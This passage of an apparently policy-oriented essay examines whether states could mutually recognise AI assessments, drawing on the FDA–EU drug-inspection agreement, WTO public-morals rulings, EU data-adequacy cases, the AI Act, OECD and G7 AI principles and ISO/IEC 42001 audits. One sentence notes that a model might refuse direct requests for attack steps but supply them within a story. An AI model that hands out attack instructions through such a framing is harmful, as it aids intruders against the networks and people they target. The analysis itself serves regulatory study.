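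The transition ended without recognition. The FDA proposed limiting the annex to some member states, and the EU refused, according to *End of TTIP*, a trade press report. The pharmaceutical trade magazine PharmTech names the protection of confidential commercial information as another main issue.

In 2012, Congress removed part of this obstacle by allowing the FDA to share some trade secrets with foreign governments that could protect them. Building trust took longer. In 2014, the FDA began sending experts to Europe to watch EU officials audit the inspectorates of all 28 members, according to *Measuring the Impact of the Pharmaceutical Annex* (Abdoo, 2019). *U.S.-EU Mutual Recognition Agreement* (FDA, 2023) adds that these audits used 78 indicators. The FDA then assessed each country itself, reviewing matters such as inspectors' training, sample reports and rules on conflicts of interest.

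The EU accepted the FDA's inspections of human medicines in 2017. The FDA recognised the first European authorities on 1 November of that year and the last one, Slovakia's, on 11 July 2019. Some recognitions were narrow, such as Slovakia's, which covers only factories that make certain chemical ingredients for medicines taken by mouth, according to the FDA's *European Union (EU) Mutual Recognition Agreement*. The FDA did not finish assessing the European authorities responsible for veterinary medicines until 29 May 2026, according to *Questions & Answers on the impact of Mutual Recognition Agreement* (2026) from the EU's medicines agency, the EMA.

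The arrangement saves work. By December 2019 the FDA had postponed 157 inspections in Europe after reading its partners' findings. But both sides may still inspect any factory themselves. The FDA explains that each regulator relies on the facts from an inspection and then decides separately what to do about them. If a European authority finds a factory non-compliant, the FDA may respond differently.

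Safety institutes could divide their work in a similar way. One institute could record what a model does when someone asks for help breaking into a network, and another could use the record without adopting the first institute's pass mark. If the two governments wanted different answers to the question about 4 June, the record would be less useful, but they could still agree on what the model had said.

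### The conditions for recognition

Nicolaidis and Shaffer call these arrangements "managed" mutual recognition because states almost never accept foreign rules or certificates without conditions. Their account includes four main conditions.

- **Similar aims.** The two regulatory systems have to be compatible enough for each state to live with the other's decisions. Different goals, or different views of risk and of scientific evidence, make this harder.
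- **Trust in the other's bodies.** A regulator needs evidence that foreign inspectors and laboratories are competent. Personal trust helps, but the relationship is steadier when it rests on knowledge of how the other system works.
- **Continued monitoring.** Rules, staff and technology change after the signing, so the parties have to keep exchanging information and checking performance.
- **A right to withdraw.** A state accepts more easily when it can go back on the arrangement. Nicolaidis and Shaffer call this the "nuclear option" and add that most agreements include it.

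States can adjust an agreement when one of these conditions is weak. They can start with a few products, as the medical-device annex did with bandages and other low-risk items. They can also accept foreign test data while making the final decision themselves, then extend the arrangement as they learn more about each other.

Such adjustments are more useful when states doubt each other's competence than when they want opposite things. Better laboratories would not help China and a state that requires candour agree on what a model should say about the killings in Beijing, because the two states want opposite answers. The adjustments are more likely to help with the network question, because China, the United States and the EU all object to computer crime, although each might doubt the others' testers or suspect them of using what they learn about a model's weaknesses.

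The public can object even when regulators are satisfied. TACD's *Briefing Paper on Mutual Recognition Agreements* (2001), by a coalition of American and European consumer groups, opposed such agreements in sensitive sectors involving health, safety or the environment. In an essay for openDemocracy, Nicolaidis writes that the left fears "social dumping" when recognition imports market rules, while libertarians fear "political dumping" when it imports curbs on free speech, and this second fear closely fits censored chatbots.

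Some of those curbs can take effect abroad without any agreement. Nicolaidis and Shaffer note that importing countries have long accepted, by default, the rules under which foreign companies make their goods. Americans, for example, bought Mexican products made under less strict labour laws without a recognition treaty. A European who uses a censored Chinese chatbot accepts the effects of a Chinese rule in the same way.

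### What the WTO requires

The Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade applies to all members of the World Trade Organization (WTO), including China, the United States and the EU. It treats rules and tests separately.

Article 2.7 of the WTO Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade requires states to give "positive consideration" to accepting foreign technical regulations as equivalent, and Britain and India repeat this duty in their trade agreement. The duty is weak, because a state fulfils it by considering a foreign rule in good faith, even if it then finds the rule inadequate.

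The duty to accept foreign test results is somewhat stronger. Under Article 6.1, members must accept the results of foreign conformity assessment "whenever possible", even if the procedures differ from their own, provided they are satisfied that the results give equivalent assurance. They may first want to consult about the competence of the foreign bodies, and accreditation (an official check on the testers) counts as evidence of that competence. Article 6.3 encourages members to negotiate recognition agreements, and the preamble to the 1998 agreement between the EU and the United States refers to this provision.

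Members must also base their technical regulations on relevant international standards, unless these would be ineffective or inappropriate for a legitimate aim. A state that wants chatbots to protect its national image could argue that no international standard serves this aim. A state challenging the rule would then dispute whether the aim is legitimate. The agreement names national security, safety and the prevention of deception as legitimate aims, among others, but aims it doesn't name can also qualify.

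### Public morals at the WTO

WTO law allows members to restrict trade when necessary to protect public morals. This exception appears in both the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), which covers goods, and the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS). GATS also allows restrictions necessary to maintain public order, but only where there is a genuine and sufficiently serious threat to a fundamental interest of society. Under both agreements, a state must also avoid arbitrary or unjustifiable discrimination between countries and disguised restrictions on trade.

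In *US–Gambling*, Antigua and Barbuda challenged American laws that stopped its companies from offering online betting to Americans. The WTO panel took public morals to mean a community's or nation's standards of right and wrong, and accepted that these vary with time, place and a society's values. In 2005 the Appellate Body, the WTO's highest tribunal, agreed that the American laws were necessary to protect public morals or maintain public order. The United States still lost on the discrimination test, because another federal law appeared to let American companies take remote bets on horse races.

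*EC–Seal Products* (2014) followed a similar course. The EU had banned most seal products because many Europeans considered commercial seal hunts cruel, and Canada and Norway objected. The Appellate Body accepted that the ban was necessary to protect public morals. It also rejected the argument that the EU had to treat the suffering of other animals the same way. But the EU's exception for indigenous hunts favoured Greenland's Inuit over Canada's in practice, and the EU had not justified the difference.

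A third case, *China–Publications and Audiovisual Products* (2009), concerned Chinese censorship more directly. The United States challenged rules that reserved the import of books, films and recordings largely for selected state-owned companies. China argued that these companies had to screen the material to protect public morals. The United States did not dispute that the prohibited content could harm public morals in China. China lost because the government could do the screening itself and let other companies import, which would restrict trade less.

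These rulings suggest that WTO law would not oblige China to admit a chatbot that gives a candid account of 4 June. China could defend its rule as a protection of public morals, public order or national security. A foreign developer's government would have a better case if it could show that Chinese regulators penalized foreign developers for chatbot answers they tolerated from domestic ones. The same reasoning would apply to a Western state that excluded censored Chinese models while ignoring similar omissions in its own models.

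Winning such a case might not achieve much. The Appellate Body has been unable to hear appeals since December 2019 because the United States has blocked the appointment of new members. A state that loses before a panel can therefore appeal and leave the dispute unresolved, unless both sides have agreed to another form of arbitration. The EU and China have agreed to one, but the United States has not.

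### Whether a chatbot is a good or a service

The Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade applies only to goods. A talking toy with a language model inside is clearly a good, so the agreement's duties to consider foreign rules and accept foreign tests apply to it. A chatbot that runs on a server abroad looks more like a service. In *US–Gambling*, the WTO treated online betting from Antigua as a service supplied across a border, and a conversation with a remote model is similar in form. Downloadable model weights are harder to classify, and no WTO ruling has done so.

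The General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS) requires less recognition than the rules for goods. Its Article VII allows a state to recognise foreign qualifications, requirements and licences, by agreement or on its own, but does not require it to. A state that does this for one country must give others a fair chance to show that they deserve the same. The duties to open a market and to treat foreign suppliers like domestic ones generally apply only to the types of service a state has listed in its commitments, and most members drew up their lists in the 1990s.

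The EU's AI Act uses methods from product law, such as conformity assessments and CE marks, and its preamble refers to the WTO rules on technical barriers to trade. China regulates generative AI mainly as a service to the public. The EU and China could therefore disagree about which WTO agreement applies before they discussed the content of an AI system's answers.

The agreement on technical barriers does not cover purchasing specifications that governments set for their own needs, and GATS largely exempts public purchasing too. The American conditions on federal AI contracts therefore fall mostly outside both. They could come under the WTO's separate agreement on government procurement, which the United States and the EU have joined but China has not.

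### Data adequacy and the Schrems cases

Trade agreements mostly concern product safety and quality. European data-protection law is a closer comparison for value requirements, because it deals with countries that protect a fundamental right differently. Companies may send personal data from the EU to another country without special safeguards if the European Commission finds that the country protects such data adequately. These findings are a form of equivalence, and the Commission reviews them periodically.

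The United States has no general federal privacy law like the EU's, so the Commission did not recognise American law as a whole. Under the Safe Harbour arrangement of 2000, American companies could promise to follow a set of privacy principles, and the Federal Trade Commission could act against those that broke their promise. Nicolaidis and Shaffer recount that, before the EU agreed to the arrangement, European data-protection officials met BBB OnLine, a private American certifier, to learn how it worked.

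Max Schrems, an Austrian privacy campaigner, complained that Facebook's transfers of data to the United States exposed Europeans to American surveillance. In *Schrems I* (2015), the European Court of Justice struck down the Commission's Safe Harbour decision. It held that a country receiving data must offer protection "essentially equivalent" to the EU's, though it does not need to copy EU law. The court also held that giving public authorities general access to the content of people's communications violates the essence of the right to private life.

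The Commission approved a replacement, Privacy Shield, in 2016. The court struck that down as well in *Schrems II* (2020), because American surveillance law did not limit access to what was strictly necessary and Europeans had no independent tribunal to complain to. Companies could still use standard contracts, but they had to check whether the destination country's law would let the recipient keep its promises.

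The United States then issued an executive order in October 2022 that limited surveillance to what was necessary and proportionate and created a Data Protection Review Court for complaints from abroad. The Commission approved the new EU–US Data Privacy Framework on 10 July 2023. Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament, challenged it, and the EU's General Court dismissed the case on 3 September 2025. Latombe appealed to the Court of Justice the following month. The General Court had assessed American law as it stood in July 2023, so its judgment gives limited reassurance about later changes by the US government.

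Japan reached its arrangement with less trouble. In 2019, after Japan had adopted supplementary rules for data arriving from the EU, the two sides recognized each other's data protection as adequate. Japan could therefore keep its general law and apply stricter rules to data from the EU, much as an AI developer might keep its main model and make a local version.

Adequacy has worked, though with interruptions, because both sides accept that people have some right to privacy. They disagree about how far the state may intrude for security. The Commission can compare safeguards and ask for stronger ones. An American agency could not assess China's chatbot rules this way, because a rule that restricts discussion of 4 June is not a safeguard for historical accuracy.

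European courts also limit what officials can concede. The Commission wanted both of the failed arrangements and had strong commercial reasons to keep data moving, but the courts struck them down. If a government accepted foreign value requirements in exchange for trade, courts that protect freedom of expression might strike down that agreement too.

### Article 39 of the AI Act

The AI Act allows for recognition of foreign assessments. Under Article 39, a testing or certification body in a country outside the EU may do the work of a European notified body if the EU has an agreement with that country. The body must meet the Act's requirements for notified bodies or ensure an equivalent level of compliance. Recital 127 in the Act's preamble says that the European Commission should actively explore and pursue such agreements. Under one, a laboratory in Tokyo could certify a system for the European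 market, but it would have to assess the system against European law.

No agreement under Article 39 appears to exist yet. The need is not urgent, because the EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems and few of these systems will need an outside body to assess them. Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026) explain in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* that biometrics is the only listed use that can require such a body, and that even developers of biometric systems may assess themselves if they fully apply the relevant harmonised standards or common specifications. Article 39 could matter more for AI in products such as medical devices, where outside assessment is already common.

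It would help little with either of the two questions put to a chatbot. General-purpose chatbots need no certificate, and the EU's AI Office, not notified bodies, supervises the duties on cyberattacks that apply to the most capable models. An agreement between the EU and another country on testing models for hacking capabilities would therefore need a different legal basis.

### What this record predicts for chatbots

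Mutual recognition is unlikely where two states want opposite rules. Even the EU, with a common court and decades of integration, lets its members keep their own rules on human dignity and their own age ratings for films. China and the United States have much less in common and share no such court.

States could in principle recognize each other's assessments for value requirements too, but a foreign laboratory would have to judge what harms China's national image without seeing the officials' grading rule. Germany refused to leave the rating of cartoons to British classifiers, even though British standards were far closer to Germany's than a foreign laboratory's would be to China's. A regulator might more readily accept transcripts of a model's answers and grade them itself.

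States have better reasons to share results from tests of AI hacking skills, and the drug-factory annex offers a usable model. They could observe each other's evaluators at work, agree on confidentiality, start with a narrow range of tests, and keep the right to repeat them. But if regulators need twenty years to trust each other's factory inspections, AI developers will have replaced their models many times before an equally thorough process ends.

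Recognition is also harder for AI models than for kettles or medicines because models can change soon after certification. A kettle's design is final when it leaves the factory, but a chatbot's operator can change its instructions or filters in minutes, so a certificate issued in March may no longer describe the service accurately in April. The FDA calls a factory inspection "a snapshot in time", and an inspection of a chatbot would go out of date much faster. An agreement would have to specify which changes require a new test and how the foreign authority would learn of them.

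Inspectors also cannot examine a model as thoroughly as a simple appliance. They can read its instructions and test it with thousands of questions, but users can phrase a request in endless ways, and inspectors cannot read from the weights what the model will say. A model might refuse to discuss 4 June in Chinese but discuss it in English, or refuse a direct request for attack steps but supply them as part of a story. Two competent and honest laboratories could therefore reach different results, which makes it harder for either to trust the other's certificate.

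Withdrawal is also less effective. Nicolaidis and Shaffer noticed this problem with satellite television, which a government could hardly block if it came to dislike the foreign rules governing the broadcasts. A state can order a company to close a chatbot service, but it cannot recall model weights that people have already downloaded. A cautious regulator would want more evidence before admitting an open model than before admitting a service it can shut down.

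AI companies may also have less reason than manufacturers to lobby for mutual recognition. A manufacturer that needs two versions of a kettle may need two production lines, while a chatbot company can often add a filter for one country and leave the rest of the service unchanged. The filter costs money, especially if each version needs its own tests, but it may still be cheaper than spending years pressing governments to accept each other's rules.

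## Shared principles: the OECD AI Principles and the G7 Hiroshima code of conduct

Trade partners accept each other's tests more readily when they already have similar aims. The best-known attempts by governments to write down shared aims for AI are the OECD AI Principles and the G7's Hiroshima code of conduct, neither of which is binding. Both give some guidance on how a model should respond to someone who wants to break into a network. But if a user asks about the Tiananmen Square crackdown of 4 June 1989, China and a state that requires candour could each cite both documents to support the answer it wants the model to give.

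### The OECD AI Principles

The Principles are part of the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the first standard on AI that governments agreed between themselves. Five of them apply to "AI actors", the organisations and individuals that build, deploy or operate AI systems:

- inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being
- respect for human rights, democratic values and the rule of law, with fairness and privacy included
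- transparency and explainability
- robustness, security and safety
- accountability

The Recommendation also gives governments five pieces of advice, mostly about research, skills and cooperation. It advises them to work across borders towards "interoperable governance" and to promote global technical standards. ISO/IEC 42001, which covers how organisations manage AI, is a later example of such a standard.

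The OECD can adopt Decisions, which bind every member that does not abstain. For AI, its members chose a Recommendation, which is "not legally binding", but adherents make a political commitment to do their best to carry it out. A committee reports on implementation from time to time. The text has no procedure for complaining that another adherent has broken a principle.

All 38 OECD members adhere to the OECD AI Principles, as do some non-members, including Argentina, Brazil and Egypt. China does not, but in June 2019 the leaders of the G20, including those of China and Russia, welcomed a set of G20 AI Principles drawn from the OECD text. The G20 version kept the sentence requiring AI actors to respect the rule of law, human rights and democratic values, so China's government has endorsed that wording.

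The OECD changed its definition of an AI system in November 2023, partly to make clear that it covers generative AI. Ministers made broader revisions to the Principles on 3 May 2024. The Principles now cover intentional and unintentional misuse, and include a recommendation that people be able to override, repair or safely shut down a system that risks causing undue harm. Under the revised principle on human rights, AI actors should also address "misinformation and disinformation amplified by AI" while respecting freedom of expression. The G20 leaders had welcomed the earlier wording, which did not mention misinformation or disinformation.

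### The Hiroshima code's eleven actions

The G7 countries (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States) agreed their code in 2023, when Japan held the presidency. The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* builds on the OECD Principles and offers "voluntary guidance" to developers of the most advanced systems. It calls on them to take eleven actions:

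1. Identify, evaluate and reduce risks before and after release, using both internal and independent testing.
2. Look for vulnerabilities, incidents and misuse once a system is in service.
3. Publish reports on a system's capabilities, limitations and appropriate uses.
4. Share information about risks and incidents with other developers, governments, civil society and researchers.
5. Adopt and disclose policies for managing risk.
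6. Secure model weights, data and servers, including against insiders.
7. Help users to recognise AI-generated content, for example with watermarks.
8. Give priority to research on societal, safety and security risks.
9. Give priority to systems that address major problems such as climate change, health and education.
10. Help to develop international technical standards, and use them where appropriate.
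11. Manage the quality of training data and protect personal data and intellectual property.

The code also describes some conduct as unacceptable, including developing or deploying systems in ways that undermine democratic values or promote crime. But it allows jurisdictions to take "their own unique approaches" to implementing the actions it lists.

Companies, universities, civil society groups and public bodies may endorse the code. Governments can support the wider process by joining its Friends Group. Brookings, an American research institute, reports that the group has grown to 57 countries and one region. Members don't need to share the G7's political system. Brunei, an absolute monarchy, and Viet Nam, a one-party state, joined in 2024, according to Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications.

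### Who checks the reports

In the code, the G7 promised tools for monitoring whether organisations follow it. The G7 later gave this task to the OECD, which launched a voluntary reporting framework in February 2025. The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* describes a questionnaire built around the eleven actions. CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation* says the original version covered risk identification, information security, transparency, governance, content authentication, safety research, and human and global interests. No heading is specifically about how a model treats political subjects, though a developer could describe this under transparency.

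The OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* requires an organisation to answer every question, attest that its answers are accurate to the best of its knowledge, and report again each year. OECD staff check that the report comes from an eligible jurisdiction, leaves no question blank and has working links, but they do not assess the substance of the answers. The OECD then publishes the report in full and lists the organisation on its website, but it does not treat the listing as an endorsement or a certificate of compliance with the code.

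The OECD can remove an organisation that gave false information or acted inconsistently with its report. But OECD staff do not check the answers, so someone else would probably have to find the discrepancy first. This makes a Hiroshima report much less useful to a foreign regulator than a test certificate. A European laboratory that certifies a kettle for New Zealand has tested the kettle, whereas a company's report may describe things that no outsider has tested.

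The first round produced 25 reports. Participants included Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Fujitsu, NTT and Salesforce, along with advisory, research and educational institutions (OECD, 2025). The OECD's *How are AI developers managing risks?* analysed 20 of the submissions.

The reporting organisations' methods varied widely. *G7 AI transparency reporting*, the OECD's summary of the findings, describes larger technology firms as more concerned with risks to society and more advanced in their evaluations. Developers of highly capable models had set capability thresholds above which they would add safeguards. Companies that sell to consumers tended to publish documents about their models, while those that supply other businesses disclosed information mainly through contracts. Larger firms were trying out watermarks and similar tools, but few organisations had adopted them.

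The OECD found that the reports were sometimes hard to compare, because the framework defined advanced AI so broadly that both leading developers and small teams working on regional language models qualified. Participants wanted clearer guidance and a shared glossary. They strongly opposed ranking the reports, because they thought it could penalise honesty and discourage others from taking part. That worry is reasonable for a voluntary scheme, but without a ranking a government cannot use the reports to decide which developers meet its requirements. Several participants also said that preparing a report had unexpectedly clarified roles and helped their technical, legal and executive teams to communicate.

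The OECD (2026) launched version 2.0 of the reporting framework on 28 May 2026, after a pilot with organisations from seven countries. It has separate questions for model developers, application developers and deployers, offers smaller companies a simpler form, and covers newer technology such as AI agents. By the launch, more than 50 organisations had pledged to use it, at least twice the number of first-round reports. They include Amazon, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, the Paris transport operator RATP and a preparatory school. Anthropic and Google, which took part in the first round, were not on the list, nor were any of the large Chinese developers. The framework is therefore spreading mostly to smaller companies and to users of AI in countries that already support the code, rather than to developers that must satisfy Chinese regulators.

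### Breaking into a network

Both texts are relevant to the question about breaking into a network. Under the OECD's safety principle, a system should not pose unreasonable security risks, even if it is misused in foreseeable ways. Under its human rights principle, AI actors should also have safeguards against intentional misuse.

The Hiroshima code is more specific. When testing a model, developers should pay attention to "offensive cyber capabilities", including helping people find and exploit vulnerabilities, and they should not promote "criminal misuse". A company whose model wrote a working attack on a named hospital for an anonymous user could hardly claim to follow the code. The code also recognises that the same capabilities can be useful for defence and might be appropriate to include in a system. A model could therefore help an employee test her own company's network but refuse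 to help an intruder.

The G7 code gives states a common starting point, but it covers only one of a test's five parts, which is what to measure. It does not specify the questions, the procedure, which answers count as real help, or how often a model may give them. One state could require a model to refuse 99 percent of harmful requests and another 80 percent, and both could say they were implementing the code. They would disagree about how strict to be, but a developer could satisfy both by meeting the higher figure, provided the model still helped legitimate users.

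### The killings of 4 June 1989

The same texts contain many words that seem relevant to the killings in Beijing. A state that requires candour could cite the OECD's references to human rights, freedom of expression and "democratic values", and argue that a model that conceals the killing of protesters from its users is inconsistent with all three.

Chinese officials could cite the same principle, because it also requires AI actors to address misinformation and disinformation. They could describe a candid account as a distortion spread by hostile foreigners. They would not need to reject "democratic values", since democracy, freedom and the rule of law are among the twelve core socialist values that the Communist Party promotes. The Principles do not define these terms or name anyone who can decide between competing readings of them.

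The reference to rights under "applicable international law" doesn't settle the matter either. The main treaty on these rights, the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, protects the freedom to seek, receive and impart information. China signed it in 1998 but has never ratified it, so it can deny that the treaty's full obligations apply. The Recommendation's preamble mentions the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which protects the same freedom but is not a treaty.

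The Hiroshima code also gives developers reasons to comply with local censorship. Its first action includes the violation of "applicable legal frameworks" among the risks that developers should consider, and its final sentence, in the action on data and intellectual property, calls for compliance with such frameworks. A company could cite these passages to argue that it has to censor its Chinese service, while a critic could cite the code's ban on undermining democratic values to argue that the censored service violates the code.

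The transparency provisions are more promising. Under the OECD principles, AI actors should provide meaningful information about a system's limitations, and the Hiroshima code's third action calls for public reports on them. Both provisions support the kind of label the court in *Cassis* recommended for liqueur. A developer could, for example, disclose that its model avoids discussing 4 June. But Chinese officials might object to a public list of the subjects a model avoids almost as much as to a candid answer about one of them.

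### Agreeing without settling the reasons

*Incompletely Theorized Agreements*, by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (1995), helps to explain why governments can agree on such texts. Sunstein describes how people who disagree about fundamental principles can still agree on a result and on a fairly narrow explanation for it. Two judges might both rule for a worker whose employer had broken a contract. One may care about fairness and the other about an efficient economy, but they can decide the case without resolving that difference. When people disagree about an abstract principle, they can look for agreement on something more particular. Sunstein considers this an important source of social stability and a way for people with different beliefs to show each other respect.

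Sunstein recognises that an agreement can also be incomplete in the opposite direction. People may accept a general principle, such as racial equality, but disagree sharply about what it requires in a particular case, and so leave others to decide how to apply it.

States can agree that a model should refuse to help a network intruder without agreeing on why. A Chinese official may want the refusal to protect social order, a European to protect personal data, and an American to protect national security. All three can also say that they respect human rights, but they agree only on those general words, and not on how a model should answer when someone asks what the army did on 4 June 1989.

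Sunstein's advice to move from abstractions to particulars therefore has opposite effects on the two questions. Officials who examined a hundred requests about hacking would probably agree on many of the answers and could build a shared grading rule from them. If they examined a hundred questions about the Tiananmen Square protests, they would discover how little they had agreed on, so a diplomat who needs every government's signature has good reason to keep that subject abstract.

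### The value of common wording

Defenders of shared principles can point to a common vocabulary as one practical result. According to the OECD, the European Union, the Council of Europe, the United States and the United Nations use its definition of an AI system in their laws or guidance. This matters because two regulators cannot easily accept each other's assessments if only one of them considers a product to be AI.

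Shared texts may also make compliance cheaper. The OECD's *Common guideposts to promote interoperability in AI risk management* (2023) compared several frameworks for managing AI risk and found that they all follow a similar process, though some elements differ. A company could then describe its process once and reuse much of the description for several authorities, if they accept it. The Hiroshima framework does not oblige governments to accept a company's report in place of their own paperwork, so for now a report may add to the company's work.

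Habuka and Socol de la Osa call the agreement behind the code "a promising signal of international alignment" in *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process*. Some of this alignment would count as regulatory interoperability, which Faveri and colleagues define as intentional overlap and consistency between rules. Their examples include national policies that follow an international organisation's principles or code of conduct.

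Yet national policies can follow the same principles and still require different things of a model. *Pluralism in AI Governance* (Wa Nkongolo, 2026) compares six jurisdictions and finds that they broadly share values such as transparency, fairness and accountability but put them into practice very differently. It lists social stability and state security among the public values that regulation serves in China. A government can cite the shared values in its national strategy and then give priority to values such as state security when it approves a chatbot.

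This happens among the OECD's own members too. The United States accepted the 2024 revision, which lists diversity, fairness and social justice among the values that AI actors should respect. In July 2025, President Trump's order on "woke AI" gave diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of the "ideological dogmas" that models bought by federal agencies must not favour. The United States did not have to leave the Recommendation to do this. American officials can argue that fairness requires political neutrality, while a European official may think it requires correcting for prejudice in a model's training data. Both can claim to follow the Principles, so a developer still has to find out what each will accept.

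The shared texts are therefore more useful for describing how a company manages risk than for deciding what its model should say. They can also mislead buyers, because someone who reads that a model is "aligned with the OECD AI Principles" learns almost nothing about how it answers political questions.

### UNESCO's Recommendation and the Council of Europe's treaty

The wording may be vague because too many governments had to accept it. Comparing the OECD Principles with two other texts can test this explanation. One has far more adherents, and the other is a treaty with fewer members.

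UNESCO, the United Nations organisation for education, science and culture, adopted its Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in November 2021. All 193 of its member states at the time, including China, accepted it. The United States was not a member then. It rejoined in 2023 and announced in 2025 that it would leave again at the end of 2026.

UNESCO's Recommendation has wider adherence than the OECD Principles but is more exact in some places, which suggests that wide adherence does not require vague language. It opposes the use of AI for social scoring and mass surveillance. It also calls on states to ensure that AI actors respect freedom of expression and access to information when systems generate, moderate or select content automatically, which plainly covers chatbots. China accepted this wording and, less than two years later, issued the Interim Measures, which require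 chatbots to represent core socialist values. The Recommendation is not binding, so no court can hold China to it.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, wrote a treaty instead. The Council of Europe (2026) describes its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence as the first legally binding international treaty meant to make the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The organisation's member states negotiated the text with the EU and eleven non-member countries, including the United States, Canada, Israel and Japan.

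The treaty is not yet in force. In October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories, including the United Kingdom and the United States, but only one ratification, by the EU on 15 May 2026. According to BABL AI's *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*, the Convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them by Council of Europe members, and takes effect about three months after the fifth. Four more parties therefore have to ratify, and at least three of them must be Council of Europe members, since the EU is not one.

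Even once it is in force, the treaty will leave parties considerable freedom. They must apply it to public authorities and to companies acting for those authorities. For other private companies, each party can either apply the treaty's main obligations or take different measures that serve the same purpose. The Dutch Treaty Database records three declarations on this choice. Norway will apply the obligations to private actors, the EU will do so through its AI Act, and Ukraine has chosen other measures. Parties also need not apply the treaty to activities that protect their national security interests, a phrase governments can read broadly.

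The Convention's provisions on democracy are the most relevant to the 4 June question. They require parties to seek to protect people's fair access to public debate and their ability to form opinions freely. A party could rely on them to keep a censored chatbot out of its schools or ministries, but the text does not specifically require this. The EU chose to implement the treaty through the AI Act, which contains no general duty to give a candid account of history, so a stricter reading is less likely in Europe.

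| Text | Who has accepted it | Legal force | Closest wording on 4 June 1989 | Closest wording on network intrusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD AI Principles | 38 OECD members and some other states | Not binding | Respect human rights and democratic values; address misinformation | No unreasonable security risks under foreseeable misuse |
| Hiroshima code | Organisations that choose to endorse it | Voluntary | Do not undermine democratic values; comply with applicable law | Test for offensive cyber capabilities; do not promote criminal misuse |
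| UNESCO Recommendation | 193 states at its adoption | Not binding | Respect free expression and access to information in automated content | Prevent unwanted harms and security risks |
| Council of Europe Convention | 21 signatories, one ratification | Binding on parties once in force | Protect access to public debate and free formation of opinions | General duties on reliability and risk |

The comparison only partly supports the idea that governments use vaguer wording to get more countries to agree. The Hiroshima code fits this idea, since only seven countries and the EU had to agree on the text and its wording on cyberattacks is the most detailed of the four. But on freedom of expression, the text with by far the most adherents is also the most direct about automated content, and the binding treaty uses looser language.

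Enforcement seems to explain the pattern better. Governments want more room for interpretation in a text that will bind them than in one nobody can enforce. But four texts are a small sample, and they also differ in other ways. A framework convention is meant to be general, and the Convention may still gain many more parties because ratification often takes years.

Even if more states joined the treaty, China might not. It did not take part in the negotiations, so it can join only after the treaty enters into force, and only if every existing party agrees to invite it. It would also have to want an invitation. If it joined, it could still argue that its chatbot rules protect national security.

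## ISO/IEC 42001: certifying how an organisation manages AI

A company can hire an outside auditor to certify that it meets ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from December 2023. This goes further than a Hiroshima report, whose substance nobody outside the company has to check. Customers in other countries can also rely on the certificate. But it covers how a company manages its AI rather than what the AI says, so a company can hold one whatever its chatbot tells people about the killings in Beijing on 4 June 1989.

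### A standard for management

A management-system standard sets rules for how an organisation makes decisions, assigns responsibility and corrects its mistakes. The best-known example is ISO 9001, which covers quality. A kettle factory with an ISO 9001 certificate has a system for catching faulty kettles, but a safety regulator will still want the kettles tested. Danish Standards' *ISO/IEC 42001* explains that the AI standard uses the same "Plan-Do-Check-Act" cycle and does not cover the details of specific AI applications.

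Any organisation that provides or uses AI can apply the standard, whether it is a model developer, a hospital or a ministry. India adopted it unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *IS/ISO/IEC 42001:2023* (2024). In March 2026 CEN, a European standards body, approved the ISO/IEC (2023) text unchanged as a European standard. Standards organisations in 34 countries, including the United Kingdom and Türkiye, had until September 2026 to make it a national standard and withdraw any conflicting national standards. These adoptions harmonize management procedures, not rules on what an AI system may do.

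### An audit, step by step

Suppose that a company with a public chatbot wants a certificate. It does most of the work itself before the auditors arrive.

1. The company sets the scope, meaning the activities and AI systems that its management system will cover. It has to consider its circumstances, which can include the law, regulators' decisions and local culture and values.
2. Top management adopts an AI policy that suits the company's purpose and commits it to meeting applicable requirements. The company then sets objectives, which should be measurable if practicable.
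3. The company decides which risks it considers acceptable. It assesses the possible consequences for itself, for individuals and for societies, and how likely they are. It must also assess the impact of foreseeable misuse.
4. The company chooses controls to reduce the risks and compares them with a reference list of 38. The list includes event logs, records of where data came from and a way for staff to report concerns. The company may leave out controls, but it must justify its choices in a "statement of applicability". Managers then approve the plan and accept any remaining risk.
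5. The company runs the system, keeps records and audits itself. Outside auditors first check its documents and readiness, then examine whether staff follow the procedures. If they don't, the auditors record a nonconformity, and the company has to correct it and deal with the cause.
6. If the certifier is satisfied, it issues a certificate that identifies the version of the statement of applicability it relied on.
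7. Auditors return at least once a year for surveillance visits, and the company needs recertification after three years. The certifier can suspend or withdraw the certificate in the meantime.

### Objectives without a pass mark

Under ISO/IEC 42001, the organisation sets its own AI objectives. Under the control on testing, it must define its tests and specify criteria for using them. The guidance mentions acceptable error rates but doesn't give any. The organisation therefore chooses all five parts of a test, including the pass mark, whereas China's national standard for generative AI sets three of them.

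The company's freedom is limited because it has promised to meet applicable requirements, and its auditors must know the law on AI. They would probably question a Chinese provider that had no procedure for filing its chatbot with the regulator. But an auditor checks whether the company has a working system for following the law, not whether each of a chatbot's answers is legal.

The question about breaking into a network shows how much discretion the standard leaves to companies. A chatbot company assessing foreseeable misuse would almost certainly have to consider intruders. Yet two companies could tolerate very different rates of harmful help and both obtain certificates, if they had justified their figures, tested their models and acted on the results. A foreign regulator could not tell from the certificates alone which model was safer.

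### Why the certificate crosses borders

A buyer in Brazil cannot easily judge a certifier in South Korea. Accreditation bodies check certifiers for competence and impartiality. Jacobs and colleagues explain that each EU country has a single national accreditor, a non-profit public authority. The United States has several accreditors, and they can be private.

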